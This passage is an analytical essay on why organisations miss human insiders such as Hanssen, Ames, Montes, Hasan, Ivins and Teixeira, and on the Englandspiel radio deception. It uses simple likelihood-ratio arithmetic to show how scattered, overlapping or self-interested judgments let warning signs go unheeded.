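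More senior people could have corrected the mistake. Several FBI managers seriously doubted that Kelley was the right man, but they tended to defer to the agents on the case. The bureau asked the Justice Department whether it could prosecute him, and sent a 70-page report that presented him as the most damaging spy since Ames and mentioned none of those doubts. Some of the managers expected the department to refuse for lack of evidence, but it couldn't judge the case properly because the FBI had left out important weaknesses and setbacks. The CIA members of the joint unit might also have objected, but the FBI didn't treat them as equal partners or keep them informed about spies outside the CIA, such as Earl Pitts, an FBI agent.

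Meanwhile, in the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across the hunt in the FBI's database, where staff had uploaded papers that should never have been there. Within a day he had the name of the CIA suspect, Kelley. One of his reasons for starting to spy again was to "save" Kelley by warning the KGB's successors about the investigation. In late 2000 the FBI obtained material on the mole from a Russian source. The agents expected it to convict Kelley, but it identified Hanssen. The FBI later exonerated Kelley.

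The CIA was a sensible place for the FBI to start, because it had recently produced Howard, Ames and Harold Nicholson, another officer who sold secrets to Russia. But the FBI had produced spies too, including Pitts, who had pleaded guilty in 1997. A reasonable list of suspects would have put the CIA first but included the FBI. The bureau is also the lead agency for catching spies in the United States, so if it chose not to search its own offices, no other agency had the job of doing so.

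### Aldrich Ames and the CIA

The CIA couldn't blame another agency so easily, since most of the lost sources were its own. It still looked first for causes other than a serving officer. It considered Howard, careless handling of each case, a breach of its communications, and a Marine guard at the Moscow embassy who was suspected for a while of letting the KGB in. These were reasonable possibilities, but each took months to rule out. In July 1988 the CIA counted 16 sources lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard could not have known about six of them.

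To confuse the CIA, the KGB used sources it had already arrested to make them appear alive and well, and it fed the CIA stories attributing the losses to bad tradecraft. American investigators recognized that some of these stories were tricks. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), this brought them no closer to concluding that the KGB must be protecting someone.

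Four people began the CIA's inquiry in October 1986. They looked for patterns among the lost cases but made no formal list of suspects. The joint unit made one in 1991. It had 198 names, and 29 of them, including Ames, received priority.

For years before then, he had given colleagues reasons to worry. The CIA posted him to Rome from 1986 to 1989, and one supervisor there remembered him as drunk about three times a week. After one embassy reception he passed out in the street and woke up in hospital. Hardly any of this reached his official record, and the CIA went on giving him jobs with access to Soviet cases. The CIA Inspector General pointed out that the drinking was poor evidence of spying. It was still a good reason to keep him away from secrets.

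His spending was much better evidence. Ames spent at least $1.4 million between April 1985 and November 1993, while his take-home pay totaled about $336,000. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. That November a colleague reported to the Counterintelligence Center, the CIA unit responsible for finding spies, that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. The colleague knew that Ames had access to the lost cases, and knew his wife's family well enough to doubt that the money came from them.

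The unit put one investigator on the question. He soon found that Ames had no mortgage and had made three large cash transactions. In January 1990, the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When he came back, the unit sent him after other leads. The CIA didn't finish the financial inquiry until after 1992. In August 1992, an officer compared Ames's bank deposits with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat in 1985 and 1986. The CIA had approved those meetings because it thought Ames was trying to recruit the diplomat. Ames had usually deposited large sums on the business day after a meeting. The records used in the comparison had been available since 1987 or 1988.

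Ames also passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, in 1986 and 1991. Both times he reacted to a question about foreign contacts or recruitment. In 1986 the examiner accepted his explanation that the Soviets probably knew who he was. In 1991 the examiner stopped the test, and a different examiner passed him four days later. A pass was weak evidence of innocence, as the figures on screening suggest. But the second pass made the investigators less suspicious of him. After that and a report from Bogotá that his wife's family was well off, they put the inquiry on hold that autumn.

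The CIA made a similar mistake to the FBI's. After Howard fled, a presidential advisory board wrote that his division had been unable "to think the unthinkable", that one of its officers might be a spy. William Casey, the director, rebuked the head of the clandestine service in June 1986, while the service was looking into the new losses. The rebuke seems to have had little effect. *Can Woolsey Pull It Off?*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes James Woolsey, the director when Ames was arrested, comparing the service to a fraternity in which an initiated member is "trusted" for life.

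This loyalty influenced the choice of investigators as well as suspects. The team was wary of asking for financial experts from elsewhere in the CIA, let alone the FBI, because outsiders might not understand the service's culture. As a result, one overworked man with little financial training examined the bank records that eventually exposed Ames. The CIA Inspector General estimated that understaffing this work delayed Ames's identification by at least two years.

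However, putting one's own office on the list of suspects can discourage its managers from supporting the hunt. Senior managers in the Soviet division said they had kept their distance because they knew they were suspects and didn't want to seem to be interfering. Their motive was decent, but it left the hunt without a powerful sponsor. The inspector general said a senior official who wasn't on the list could have taken charge.

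### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military. She had spied for Cuba since joining in 1985. In 1996 a colleague told a DIA security officer that he thought she might be under Cuban influence, though he had little more than a feeling to go on. The officer interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away.

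Four years later, the same officer heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. He remembered Montes, saw that she fitted the description, and took her name to the bureau. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. The colleague's suspicion helped catch her, largely because the officer who had heard it was still in his job and remembered it.

It would be harsh to blame the DIA for not catching Ana Montes in 1996. A colleague's unease about her sympathies was weak evidence, since so few employees are spies, and an interview was a reasonable response. But the DIA learned very little from the interview, because people are so bad at spotting lies face to face. The DIA could usefully have compared the suspicion with whatever the FBI knew about Cuban agents, both then and at intervals afterwards.

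### What the three cases have in common

| | Hanssen | Ames | Montes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | FBI | CIA | DIA |
| Spied | 1979 to 2001, with gaps | 1985 to 1994 | 1985 to 2001 |
| Payment | About $600,000 | About $2.5 million | Almost none |
| Polygraph while spying | Never tested | Passed in 1986 and 1991 | Passed in 1994 |
| Early report | Brother-in-law, August 1990 | Colleague, November 1989 | Colleague, 1996 |
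| First response | Supervisor dismissed it | One part-time investigator | One interview |
| From report to arrest | 10½ years | 4¼ years | About 5 years |

In all three cases, somebody who knew the spy spoke up years before the arrest, but the first person to hear the report lacked the means or the inclination to test it properly. All three spies also worked on the country they were spying for, which gave them access to the most valuable secrets and an innocent reason to handle them. Ames could even meet his Soviet contact openly, with his employer's permission.

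The three spies differed in many other ways. Ames flaunted his money, while Hanssen's colleagues saw a devout father of six who didn't spend ostentatiously. Montes spied for her beliefs, so her bank account would have shown nothing suspicious. Ames was a poor performer and Hanssen a mediocre one, but Montes excelled at her job. A security office looking for another Ames after 1994 would have missed her.

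An agency's refusal to suspect its own people was decisive only in Hanssen's case. At the CIA, it slowed the start of the search, which then suffered more from distraction and a lack of staff. At the DIA, the security officer looked into a colleague but didn't learn enough.

Three caught spies can't show how common any of these features is among honest employees. The Ames hunt offers one comparison. In 1988 a CIA employee reported that another officer in the Soviet division was spending far more than his or her salary. That officer also had access to some of the lost cases and had trouble with polygraphs. A year-long investigation found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames had prepared much the same excuse for his money, which may be one reason the next report of a rich colleague with a rich spouse didn't seem urgent.

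### Angleton's hunt

Searching for spies inside one's own agency can also go badly wrong. James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. One of his friends had been Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who turned out to be a Soviet spy, and Angleton became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the CIA as well. His main source was Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961. Golitsyn said the CIA had a mole whose name began with K, and he warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

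Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in 1964 and seemed to fit the warning. He said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, so it mattered a great deal whether he was honest. The CIA locked him up without trial for more than three years, much of that time in a windowless concrete cell. He never confessed to being a plant, and the CIA eventually released him, accepted him as genuine and paid him as a consultant, though a few of the officers involved continued to believe he was a fake. Angleton distrusted Nosenko, but the CIA's Soviet division ran the imprisonment, and historians still argue about how much Angleton was to blame.

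The hunt also damaged the careers of CIA officers. Peter Karlow came under suspicion partly because his name began with K, and the CIA forced him out in 1963. Paul Garbler, its first station chief in Moscow, spent years in minor posts without knowing why. Congress later passed a law allowing the CIA to compensate people like them. Angleton's staff never identified a mole among the CIA's officers. By the early 1970s, their suspicion of Soviet volunteers had badly hampered the agency's efforts to recruit sources in Moscow.

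The first letter of a surname is poor evidence. If one officer in 25 has a surname beginning with K, even an accurate tip about the letter makes each of them only 25 times as likely to be the mole as before. With one mole among 10,000 employees, that is a 1 in 400 chance. Those odds might justify a discreet look at travel records, but not ending a career. The tip may also have been wrong. According to Crime Library, a popular true-crime site, only two of Golitsyn's 173 leads proved useful, and after 1962 he mostly repeated material from files that Angleton had let him read. If so, Angleton was mistaking the CIA's own guesses for confirmation.

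Some of the damage began with a correct lead. Golitsyn's information pointed to a spy at the Norwegian embassy in Moscow, and suspicion fell on Ingeborg Lygren, who had been the ambassador's secretary. She was innocent, and the spy was Gunvor Haavik, the secretary she had replaced. As with Kelley three decades later, the hunters were right that there was a spy but suspected the wrong person, who happened to fit the lead.

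### Did the memory of Angleton protect Ames?

The CIA forced Angleton out in 1974, and in 1978 it assigned Cleveland Cram, a veteran officer, to investigate Angleton's career. The Intercept (2018) calls the mole hunt at the end of that career "disastrous". When Ames was arrested in 1994, Woolsey argued that the CIA's attitude to counterintelligence was partly a reaction against the Angleton years. On this view, managers had seen what a mole hunt could do to innocent people and were slow to start another.

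The CIA Inspector General partly agreed. His 1994 report on Ames traced the weakness of the hunt to a counterintelligence function that had never recovered its legitimacy after Angleton's "excesses". But he added that the "Angleton Syndrome" had become a canard, which people used to play down the importance of counterintelligence. Both can be true, because a manager who doesn't want to spend money on a mole hunt can cite Angleton whether or not he worries about repeating the Nosenko case.

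The FBI had no traumatic mole hunt like Angleton's in its past, yet it was less ready than the CIA to suspect its own people. After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers asked for random polygraph tests of their staff, and the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false accusations. The comparison isn't clean, because the FBI had fewer losses of its own to explain, but it suggests that ordinary loyalty would have slowed the CIA even without the memory of Angleton.

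The Angleton explanation also doesn't fit the particular delays very well. It might explain why the CIA went five years without a formal list of suspects, although the officers involved said they kept the effort small to avoid alerting the mole. It doesn't explain why nobody took over the Ames inquiry when its only investigator went on a training course. By then the CIA had a named suspect, a credible report and three large cash transactions, and the next step was to write to some banks. Angleton's victims suffered because the CIA acted on very weak evidence, whereas a quiet letter to a bank would have harmed nobody. The memory of Angleton probably lowered the standing of counterintelligence work, and so the number of people doing it, but it seems a poor excuse for not writing the letters until June 1992.

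## How warning signs are seen but never put together

The evidence against an insider is often scattered among several people, each holding a piece too weak to act on. The CIA had more to work with in 1989, when a colleague reported Aldrich Ames's spending, because it had a name and a team looking for a mole.

Suppose a storekeeper is stealing. His manager notices a lot of corrections in the stock records, a workmate hears that he owes money, and a guard sees him come in on Sundays. Each sign is five times as common among thieves as among honest storekeepers. If one storekeeper in 1,000 is a thief, and missing a thief is 20 times as harmful as investigating an honest man, an investigation is justified only by evidence about 50 times as common among thieves as among honest storekeepers. The manager, the workmate and the guard have one sign each, so each is right not to start an investigation.

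If the three signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

5 × 5 × 5 = 125

Together, the three signs raise the chance that he is a thief from 0.1% to about 11%, and an investigation is worthwhile above about 5%. Any two of the signs multiply the odds by only 25, which raises the chance to about 2.4%. So even if the manager and the workmate compared notes, they would be right to leave him alone unless they also heard from the guard.

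It is a mistake to keep quiet about a warning sign because it is too weak to justify an investigation. Reporting a sign to an office that keeps such reports on file is a much smaller step than investigating someone, so it requires much less evidence. This only works if such an office exists, and the FBI had none in 1990, when Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law told a supervisor he was worried about Hanssen.

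### When the signs overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if one sign doesn't make the others more likely, either among thieves or among honest people. Real signs often share a cause. An honest storekeeper going through a divorce may owe money to a lawyer, come in on Sundays to get out of the house, and make mistakes in the records because he isn't sleeping.

Suppose each of three warning signs appears in half of thieves and a tenth of honest storekeepers. If the signs are independent among thieves, 12.5% of thieves show all three. The table shows how strongly the three signs together indicate theft, depending on how much they overlap among honest storekeepers.

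| Chance that an honest man who shows one or two of the signs also shows the next | Honest men who show all three | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.1% | 125 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 31 |
| 30% | 0.9% | 14 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5 |

Even the mild overlap in the second row takes the total below 50. In the last row, three signs are no stronger evidence than one. Overlap among thieves raises the total, as would happen if debt drove most of them to steal. Whoever collects the reports therefore needs to ask whether a single innocent explanation could account for them all, and whether three people are repeating one rumour.

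### "Not in my organization"

Collecting warning signs achieves little if the person who receives them already assumes that betrayal can't happen in their organization. Bunn and Sagan call this assumption NIMO, for "not in my organization".

"A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats" lists ten lessons from past insider cases. The first concerns NIMO ("not in my organization"), the belief that serious insider threats happen only elsewhere. Managers also wrongly assume that background checks will solve the problem, that someone will read red flags properly, that insiders don't conspire, and that staff follow security rules. They rely on a single safeguard and forget that insiders know how to get around it. They neglect disgruntled employees and the harm people can do without malice. They also focus so much on prevention that they don't prepare to limit the damage.

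The main example of NIMO ("not in my organization") is the murder of Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India. In June 1984 she sent the army against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest site in Sikhism. Death threats followed, and her security staff brought in more guards. The officer in charge later said they had been trying to prevent an attack from outside and hadn't foreseen one from within the house. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed members of one community from her own home. On 31 October two of the Sikh guards shot her. One was a longstanding favourite, and the other had recently joined the detail.

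Better sharing of information wouldn't have saved her, because she already knew about the threats and the anger over the temple. Her objection was also serious. A guard's religion was weak evidence that he would kill her, and the proposal would have treated loyal men as suspects because of their faith. Restricting all guards, regardless of religion, would have avoided this problem, but her staff would have had to accept that a guard might be a threat.

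### Nidal Hasan

On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee investigated what the government had known about him. *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), the report by the committee's two leading members, concluded that the Defense Department and the FBI together had enough information to detect his radicalisation but failed to understand or act on it.

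| Who | What they knew | Why it stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates and an instructor | He defended suicide bombing, and the class protested so loudly at one talk that the instructor ended it after two minutes | Some classmates reported him, but his superiors didn't act |
| Director of his psychiatric training | He was lazy, and his draft for a required medical talk consisted almost entirely of references to the Koran | The programme had no standards for such talks, so a revised version passed |
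| Officer who assigned him to Fort Hood | He was a poor psychiatrist, and there were serious concerns about his views | Superiors thought that the many psychiatrists at a large base could keep an eye on him |
| FBI-led task force in San Diego | He had written to a suspected terrorist | It passed the case to Washington and eventually dropped its objections to the result |
| FBI-led task force in Washington | It had his first messages and his official evaluations | It believed the evaluations and interviewed nobody |

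Within the Army, the signs weren't especially scattered. Both of Hasan's programme directors ranked him in the bottom quarter, and the officer who sent him to Fort Hood told a colleague there, "you're getting our worst." But his official evaluations were more favourable, and one praised his work on Islam and terrorism as having "extraordinary potential" to inform national policy.

Nidal Hasan's evaluations did the most harm when they reached the FBI. In January 2009, the San Diego task force sent Washington a memo about his first messages. He had written to Anwar al-Awlaki, a senior figure in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, according to political scientist Amy Zegart in *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel discussion from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The first message asked whether a Muslim soldier who killed fellow American soldiers would be a martyr.

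Washington gave the job to an investigator on loan from a Defense Department unit that mostly handles fraud and waste. He began on the last day of a 90-day deadline and finished in four hours. The messages were strong evidence because very few honest officers would write to al-Awlaki. But Hasan's evaluations suggested an innocent reason for writing, since an officer doing valued research on Islamic extremism might well contact an extremist. On that assumption, the messages were much weaker evidence, and the investigator closed the case. Hasan's colleagues could have quickly corrected the mistake, but the investigator decided not to interview them, partly because doing so might reveal San Diego's investigation of al-Awlaki and partly because it might hurt Hasan's career.

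An agent in San Diego thought this work was so "slim" that he wondered whether Hasan was a secret informant for the Washington office. He had a colleague complain, Washington defended its decision, and nobody took the dispute to headquarters. The Washington investigator expected San Diego to send him anything new, while San Diego assumed he could look up later messages in an FBI database. He had no access to the database and didn't know it existed. Zegart counts 16 further messages that neither office connected with the case, including one in which Hasan offered al-Awlaki his help. A supervisor in Washington later said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen these messages.

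The Senate committee blames the Army's inaction mainly on poor judgment by officers, who already had the authority to discipline or remove Hasan. One officer who had reported him thought that "political correctness" and fear of discrimination complaints had protected him, though none of his superiors gave that as their reason. Zegart puts more weight on incentives. The Army had only 83% of the medical officers it needed and was especially short of mental health staff. Its evaluation forms were mostly yes-or-no boxes, with no space for a worrying remark unless the writer wanted to block a promotion. Disciplining Hasan would have taken months of work, while a transfer handed him to someone else. Bunn and Sagan report that soldiers say a bad officer is "packaged for export" when he gets a good review so that another command will take him.

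Zegart notes that the Pentagon disciplined nine of Hasan's superiors, and argues that when nine people make the same bad decision, the system they work in is probably the cause. That seems right, although the nine didn't judge him independently, since officers who received him from another post saw the same flattering evaluations.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins was a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 as investigators closed in, so the case never went to trial. According to the Associated Press (2011), a scientific panel found that the FBI had overstated its laboratory evidence, but the panel didn't contradict the conclusion that he was responsible.

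The signs reached people who had little reason to talk to one another. *How governments and companies can prevent the next insider attack* (Bunn and Sagan, 2017) describes an email in which Ivins complained to a colleague of growing paranoia and imagined a newspaper headline about a paranoid man working with anthrax. Colleagues attributed such signs to eccentricity. In the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation discussion, Sagan says that a junior therapist was worried enough to ask her boss whether she should warn people who might be in danger. The boss told her to write a report, then didn't read it because it was too long. A woman at the laboratory told her boss that she was afraid of Ivins, and he suggested that she work in another part of the building for a while, since Ivins would soon retire.

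The Army could have learned much of this from Ivins's medical history. A panel of mostly psychiatrists, authorised by a federal judge to study his records, found that information about his disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record", as quoted by Good Morning America. The Army still gave him a security clearance in September 2004, according to CBS News, and the rules didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. He kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the attacks until the FBI raided his house in November 2007.

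Some of these signs may have come too late to prevent the letters. The woman's complaint, for example, came when Ivins was apparently close to retirement. Therapists' notes also don't normally reach employers, for the good reason that patients who expect them to will say less or stay away. But a woman's fear of a man who worked with anthrax called for some inquiry into him, even if no one could have foreseen an attack.

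### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old airman in an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He shared top-secret documents, some of them about the war in Ukraine, with other users of the chat service Discord, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* explains that the Air Force inspector general examined the unit separately from the criminal case. Members of the unit knew that Teixeira was looking at intelligence he didn't need, but the inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking it (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Some members knew of as many as four incidents. A few had a fairly complete picture and deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared the officials would "overreact".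 The Air Force disciplined 15 people (WBUR, 2023).

Four incidents of snooping are weaker evidence of dishonesty than four unrelated signs, because an honest but curious airman might do all four. Snooping after a warning is stronger evidence. According to memos that prosecutors filed in court, superiors told Teixeira to stop in the autumn of 2022, and a colleague saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job again the following January. Most honest but curious people would presumably have stopped after the warning. Someone who knew only about the January incident couldn't have seen how serious it was, so the unit did more damage by handling each incident informally than the loss of one report would suggest.

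### Why staff keep quiet

Unlike the storekeeper's colleagues, who stayed silent because each had too little evidence, some people in Teixeira's unit had plenty and still kept it from security officials. The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken offered an explanation for this kind of behaviour in *Organizational Silence* (2000). They argue that managers who dislike criticism, and who believe that employees are selfish and that management knows best, tend to punish or ignore bad news. Their staff discuss what happened to the last person who spoke up, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

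That paper sets out a theory. For evidence, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in a study published in 2003, and 85% said they had at some time felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being viewed negatively, for example as a troublemaker. Forty interviews can't show how common silence is in general, and most of the concerns were about matters such as a manager's competence or how the company was run. Reporting a colleague for possible treachery is probably harder, because the reporter may also ruin an innocent friend.

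Bunn describes an employee at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant who reported that a colleague with a rare skill in processing uranium was acting strangely. The plant took the colleague off the work for a couple of weeks while it investigated. The boss then asked the employee what he had done, because the work would now be weeks behind. Bunn expects that the employee will never report anyone again, and anyone who heard the story probably learned the same lesson.

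If silence spreads this way, having more witnesses may not help much. Suppose five people see a sign and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 83%. If they all base their decision on the same story about a boss, the chance could be close to 30%. This silence costs employers money, since tips uncover more frauds than any other method.

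### Signs that look clear only afterwards

Warning signs are easy to find once the culprit is known. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the United States failed to anticipate the Japanese attack of 1941. American officials had a good deal of relevant intelligence, but it was mixed with a mass of information that pointed to other targets or to nothing, and it was not obvious which reports mattered until after the attack.

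An inquiry into an insider already knows who the culprit is. It lists the signs he showed, and usually leaves out the ones he didn't show and the honest colleagues who looked just as bad. Suppose an employer tracks eight independent signs, each shown by half of deceivers and a tenth of honest employees. If someone shows three of them, those three signs alone are 125 times as likely for a deceiver as for an honest employee. But each missing sign is only about 0.56 times as likely for a deceiver (0.5/0.9), so the five missing signs reduce the overall ratio to less than 7. Among 10,000 employees, 10 of them deceivers, about 380 honest people and eight or nine deceivers would show at least three signs.

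Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insider sabotage against computer systems in which supervisors or co-workers had already noticed worrying behaviour by 97% of the culprits. In 92% of cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. Judging how strongly either sign points to sabotage also requires knowing how common it is among honest employees. If 60% of them had also worried somebody at some point, saboteurs would be only 1.6 times as likely as honest employees to have done so.

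Good comparisons with honest employees are rare. In one of the few, from 1993, Judith Collins and Frank Schmidt gave personality tests to 365 people in prison for white-collar crime and 344 people in positions of authority at work. The prisoners scored as clearly less dependable and more willing to disregard rules. But they took the tests after being caught, and prison may have affected their answers. The study also measured personality, which colleagues can only guess at, and didn't match each offender with an honest person in the same job. Such a match might find honest people with the same warning signs, like the CIA officer whose suspicious wealth turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. The psychiatrists and others who studied Ivins didn't attempt a profile, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of them believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

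In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts went further than Wohlstetter, arguing that some intelligence failures are inevitable because the usual remedies create new problems. If an agency encourages its analysts to warn more often, for example, it gets more false alarms, and its leaders start to ignore them. An office that collected every sign about every employee could also produce so many false alarms that its leaders ignored them.

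Lieberman and Collins tried to limit hindsight by judging officials only on information that was readily available at the time, and by asking what other priorities those officials had. Some hindsight remains, because the description of Hasan as a "ticking time bomb" comes from interviews with witnesses who already knew about the shooting. They also don't report how many harmless officers had alarmed their classmates.

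But much of the evidence about Hasan predates the shooting. Classmates had reported him to superiors, and the San Diego agent had objected months earlier that nobody had interviewed him. In Teixeira's unit, the rules already required people to report what they saw. Nobody had to predict a massacre or a leak to have grounds to act. Hasan often missed work or was unavailable when he was the doctor on call, which would have been a reason to take him off duty even if he had never mentioned religion.

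## Why valuable sources and profitable employees are checked less

The Army kept Nidal Hasan partly because it was short of psychiatrists, although hardly anyone thought he was a good one. An insider who seems excellent at the job can be even harder to question.

Suppose a regional manager hires a salesman who doubles the region's sales, which earns her a bonus and a reputation for spotting talent. Then a clerk notices that some of the new customers' addresses don't exist. If the sales are fake, so is the manager's success, so the clerk's discovery threatens her as well as the salesman. The salesman says the addresses are typing errors, and she accepts this. She also lets him skip the usual calls to confirm orders, because he is busy and the calls annoy customers.

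High sales don't give the company itself a reason to check less. Wrongly accusing a star salesman harms the company more than wrongly accusing an average one, but a star who invents his sales also does more harm. If both harms double, the evidence needed to justify an investigation stays the same.

The manager's own stakes are different. Suppose she would lose 30 points of standing by exposing the salesman now, because she hired and praised him. If she leaves a fraud alone, there is a 25% chance that he is exposed while she is still in the job, in which case she would lose 60 points. She therefore loses 15 points on average by leaving him alone, half as much as by exposing him, so she does better by not checking even if she is certain he is a fraud. Stronger evidence would not change her mind, though it would change the mind of a manager who merely thinks fraud is rare. Few people are this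 calculating. More often, the same interests probably make an innocent explanation seem more convincing than it should.

A deceiver can also fake the success that protects him from scrutiny. A salesman who invents orders looks better with each one, so a bigger fraud can lead to fewer checks.

The same events could also occur because the company has one overworked clerk and bad software, so nobody checks any salesman properly. In that case, people should mostly miss the signs, whether the salesman performs well or badly. If the salesman's success protects him, people will notice the signs and explain them away, while someone who shares none of the credit for that success will act on the same evidence.

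### The Englandspiel

Britain set up the Special Operations Executive (SOE) in 1940 to encourage sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. SOE began sending agents to the Netherlands in 1941, and one of the first was Huub Lauwers, a radio operator. German forces arrested him in The Hague on 6 March 1942, and Hermann Giskes of German military intelligence (the Abwehr) had him keep transmitting to London under supervision. The operation that followed became known as the Englandspiel, or "England game".

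SOE had prepared for this by giving each operator a security check, a deliberate mistake to include in every message. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, a history of the operation, Lauwers had to misspell the 16th character or one at a multiple of 16, such as the 32nd. If the Germans caught him, he could transmit for them as long as he left out the check. London would then know he was a prisoner and could feed the Germans false information. Lauwers told his captors that his check was to write "step" or "stip" instead of "stop".

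He sent his first message under German direction on 19 March, without the real check. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was still receiving SOE's radio traffic, and its staff told SOE that the check was missing. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed sending an agent but allowed a supply drop. On the night of 27 March, SOE parachuted in Nol Baatsen, and a German informer who knew the password was waiting for him.

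Blizard's explanation was weak. Lauwers had sent 17 messages before his arrest, all with the check, which suggests he would forget or garble it perhaps 5% of the time. If a captured operator leaves out the check 80% of the time, a missing check is 16 times as likely from a prisoner as from a free man. Captured operators also weren't rare, unlike spies in an ordinary office. If one operator in five was in German hands, the missing check would have raised the chance that Lauwers was a prisoner from 20% to 80%.

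Cutting off a genuine operator would also have been a serious mistake, so SOE had good reason to hesitate. But it could have held back further agents while it tested him, and hesitating became harder to justify as the signs accumulated. TracesOfWar explains that SOE looked into each missing check separately and didn't review an operator's messages over a longer period. SOE could therefore find an innocent explanation for each omission.

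In May 1942 the Germans captured another operator, Han Jordaan, and transmitted in his name without his security check. SOE replied by telling him not to forget it and to teach another operator how to use one. The Independent calls a reply of this kind "stupid". It certainly helped the Germans, who learned from it that something was missing and more or less forced Jordaan to give them the real check. In July they captured Gerard van Hemert, who refused to reveal his. Staff in London wrote on his telegrams that the check was missing, but SOE stayed in contact.

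MI6, by contrast, broke off contact when it saw the same sign. In February 1942 the Germans had made one of its operators, Willem van der Reyden, transmit under their control, and he left out his check. A CIA file on Joseph Schreieder, the German security police officer who worked with Giskes, also describes a failed attempt to get an answer from London through van der Reyden. In October 1942 the Germans tried again with the radio of another captured MI6 agent, and MI6 broke off contact after the first message.

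SOE mainly judged messages by their content, which Giskes wrote. In August 1942, after SOE had ordered an attack on a German radio station at Kootwijk, German troops staged one with blank ammunition. A message on Lauwers's radio described a brave failure, and Dutch newspapers carried a story about it. The attack's supposed leader was Thijs Taconis, who had been a prisoner since March. Blizard replied that Taconis had won a British decoration.

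But Giskes couldn't produce the agents themselves. When London asked George Jambroes, the leader of its planned secret army, to come back and report, the Germans first replied that he was indispensable and then that he had died in a gunfight. London appointed a new leader and asked for him too, and the Germans reported that he had also died. By May 1943 none of the agents sent for the secret army had returned to England, although the plan had always been that some would.

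Early in 1943, Leo Marks, SOE's young head of codes, noticed that messages from agents in the Netherlands contained no encoding mistakes. Rouse (1998), in *The lighter side of sabotage*, a review of Marks's memoir, explains that about a fifth of agents' messages reached London too scrambled to read, because frightened operators made mistakes. If a fifth of genuine messages are scrambled, the chance that 30 in a row will be readable is about 0.1%. Marks concluded that German experts were encoding the Dutch messages in a comfortable office. He tested this by sending a message so muddled that only a professional cryptographer could read it. A real agent would have sent a request to repeat it, but none came. His superiors said they were still unconvinced.

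In August 1943 two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison and set out for England. Giskes used the captured radios to tell London that both men had become German spies. When they arrived in February 1944 and described what had happened, SOE arrested them. Giskes ended the deception himself on 1 April with a radio message thanking the heads of the Dutch section for their "long and successful co-operation".

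*Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of the official history, reports that the Germans had captured more than 50 agents and taken control of 18 radio transmitters. Nearly all the agents died, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp. The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on the supply flights.

### Why SOE kept believing

The people who kept believing in the network were mostly those who ran it. By 1943 SOE had promised Britain's military chiefs a large secret army in the Netherlands. Rouse thinks SOE feared that if the truth came out, MI6 would take it over or it would have no part in the invasion of Europe. The air force, which had no such stake in the network, stopped its flights over the Netherlands when it was losing more than 10% of them, compared with a normal 1 to 3%. The Dutch colonel who supplied SOE with agents had approved the secret army and long believed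 in it, but from the end of May 1943 he refused to provide more agents.

There is also a lot of evidence for simple incompetence. SOE had grown quickly and trained many of its people badly. Its agents carried weak transmitters, so messages often arrived garbled, and a check that depended on one wrong letter was easy to miss among the errors. Clerks often decoded only the parts of a message that seemed relevant and skipped the letters containing the check. This probably explains why nobody noticed when Lauwers, by his own account, hid the word "caught" among meaningless letters. MI6 burned the telegrams after the war, so historians can't confirm that he did. Marks's story also rests largely on his memoir, and his first report of his suspicions is missing from the archives.

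Garbled messages and tired clerks can't explain what happened after someone wrote on a telegram that the check was missing. MI6 found the fault in Lauwers's message and passed it on, so poor decoding can't have caused Blizard's mistake. MI6 may have trusted its own checks more because they were better designed, which weakens the comparison a little. But that difference in design doesn't explain why SOE told Jordaan to remember his check without first asking him a question only a free man could safely answer.

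Van der Mandele, a Dutch economist who has written about the affair, notes that the Dutch section wasn't the only part of SOE to ignore signs of captured radios, and the Germans ran a similar deception in France for ten months. This suggests that the problem was wider than Blizard and his successor. But every section had both inexperienced staff and a network it wanted to keep, so the pattern doesn't show which of these led to the mistakes.

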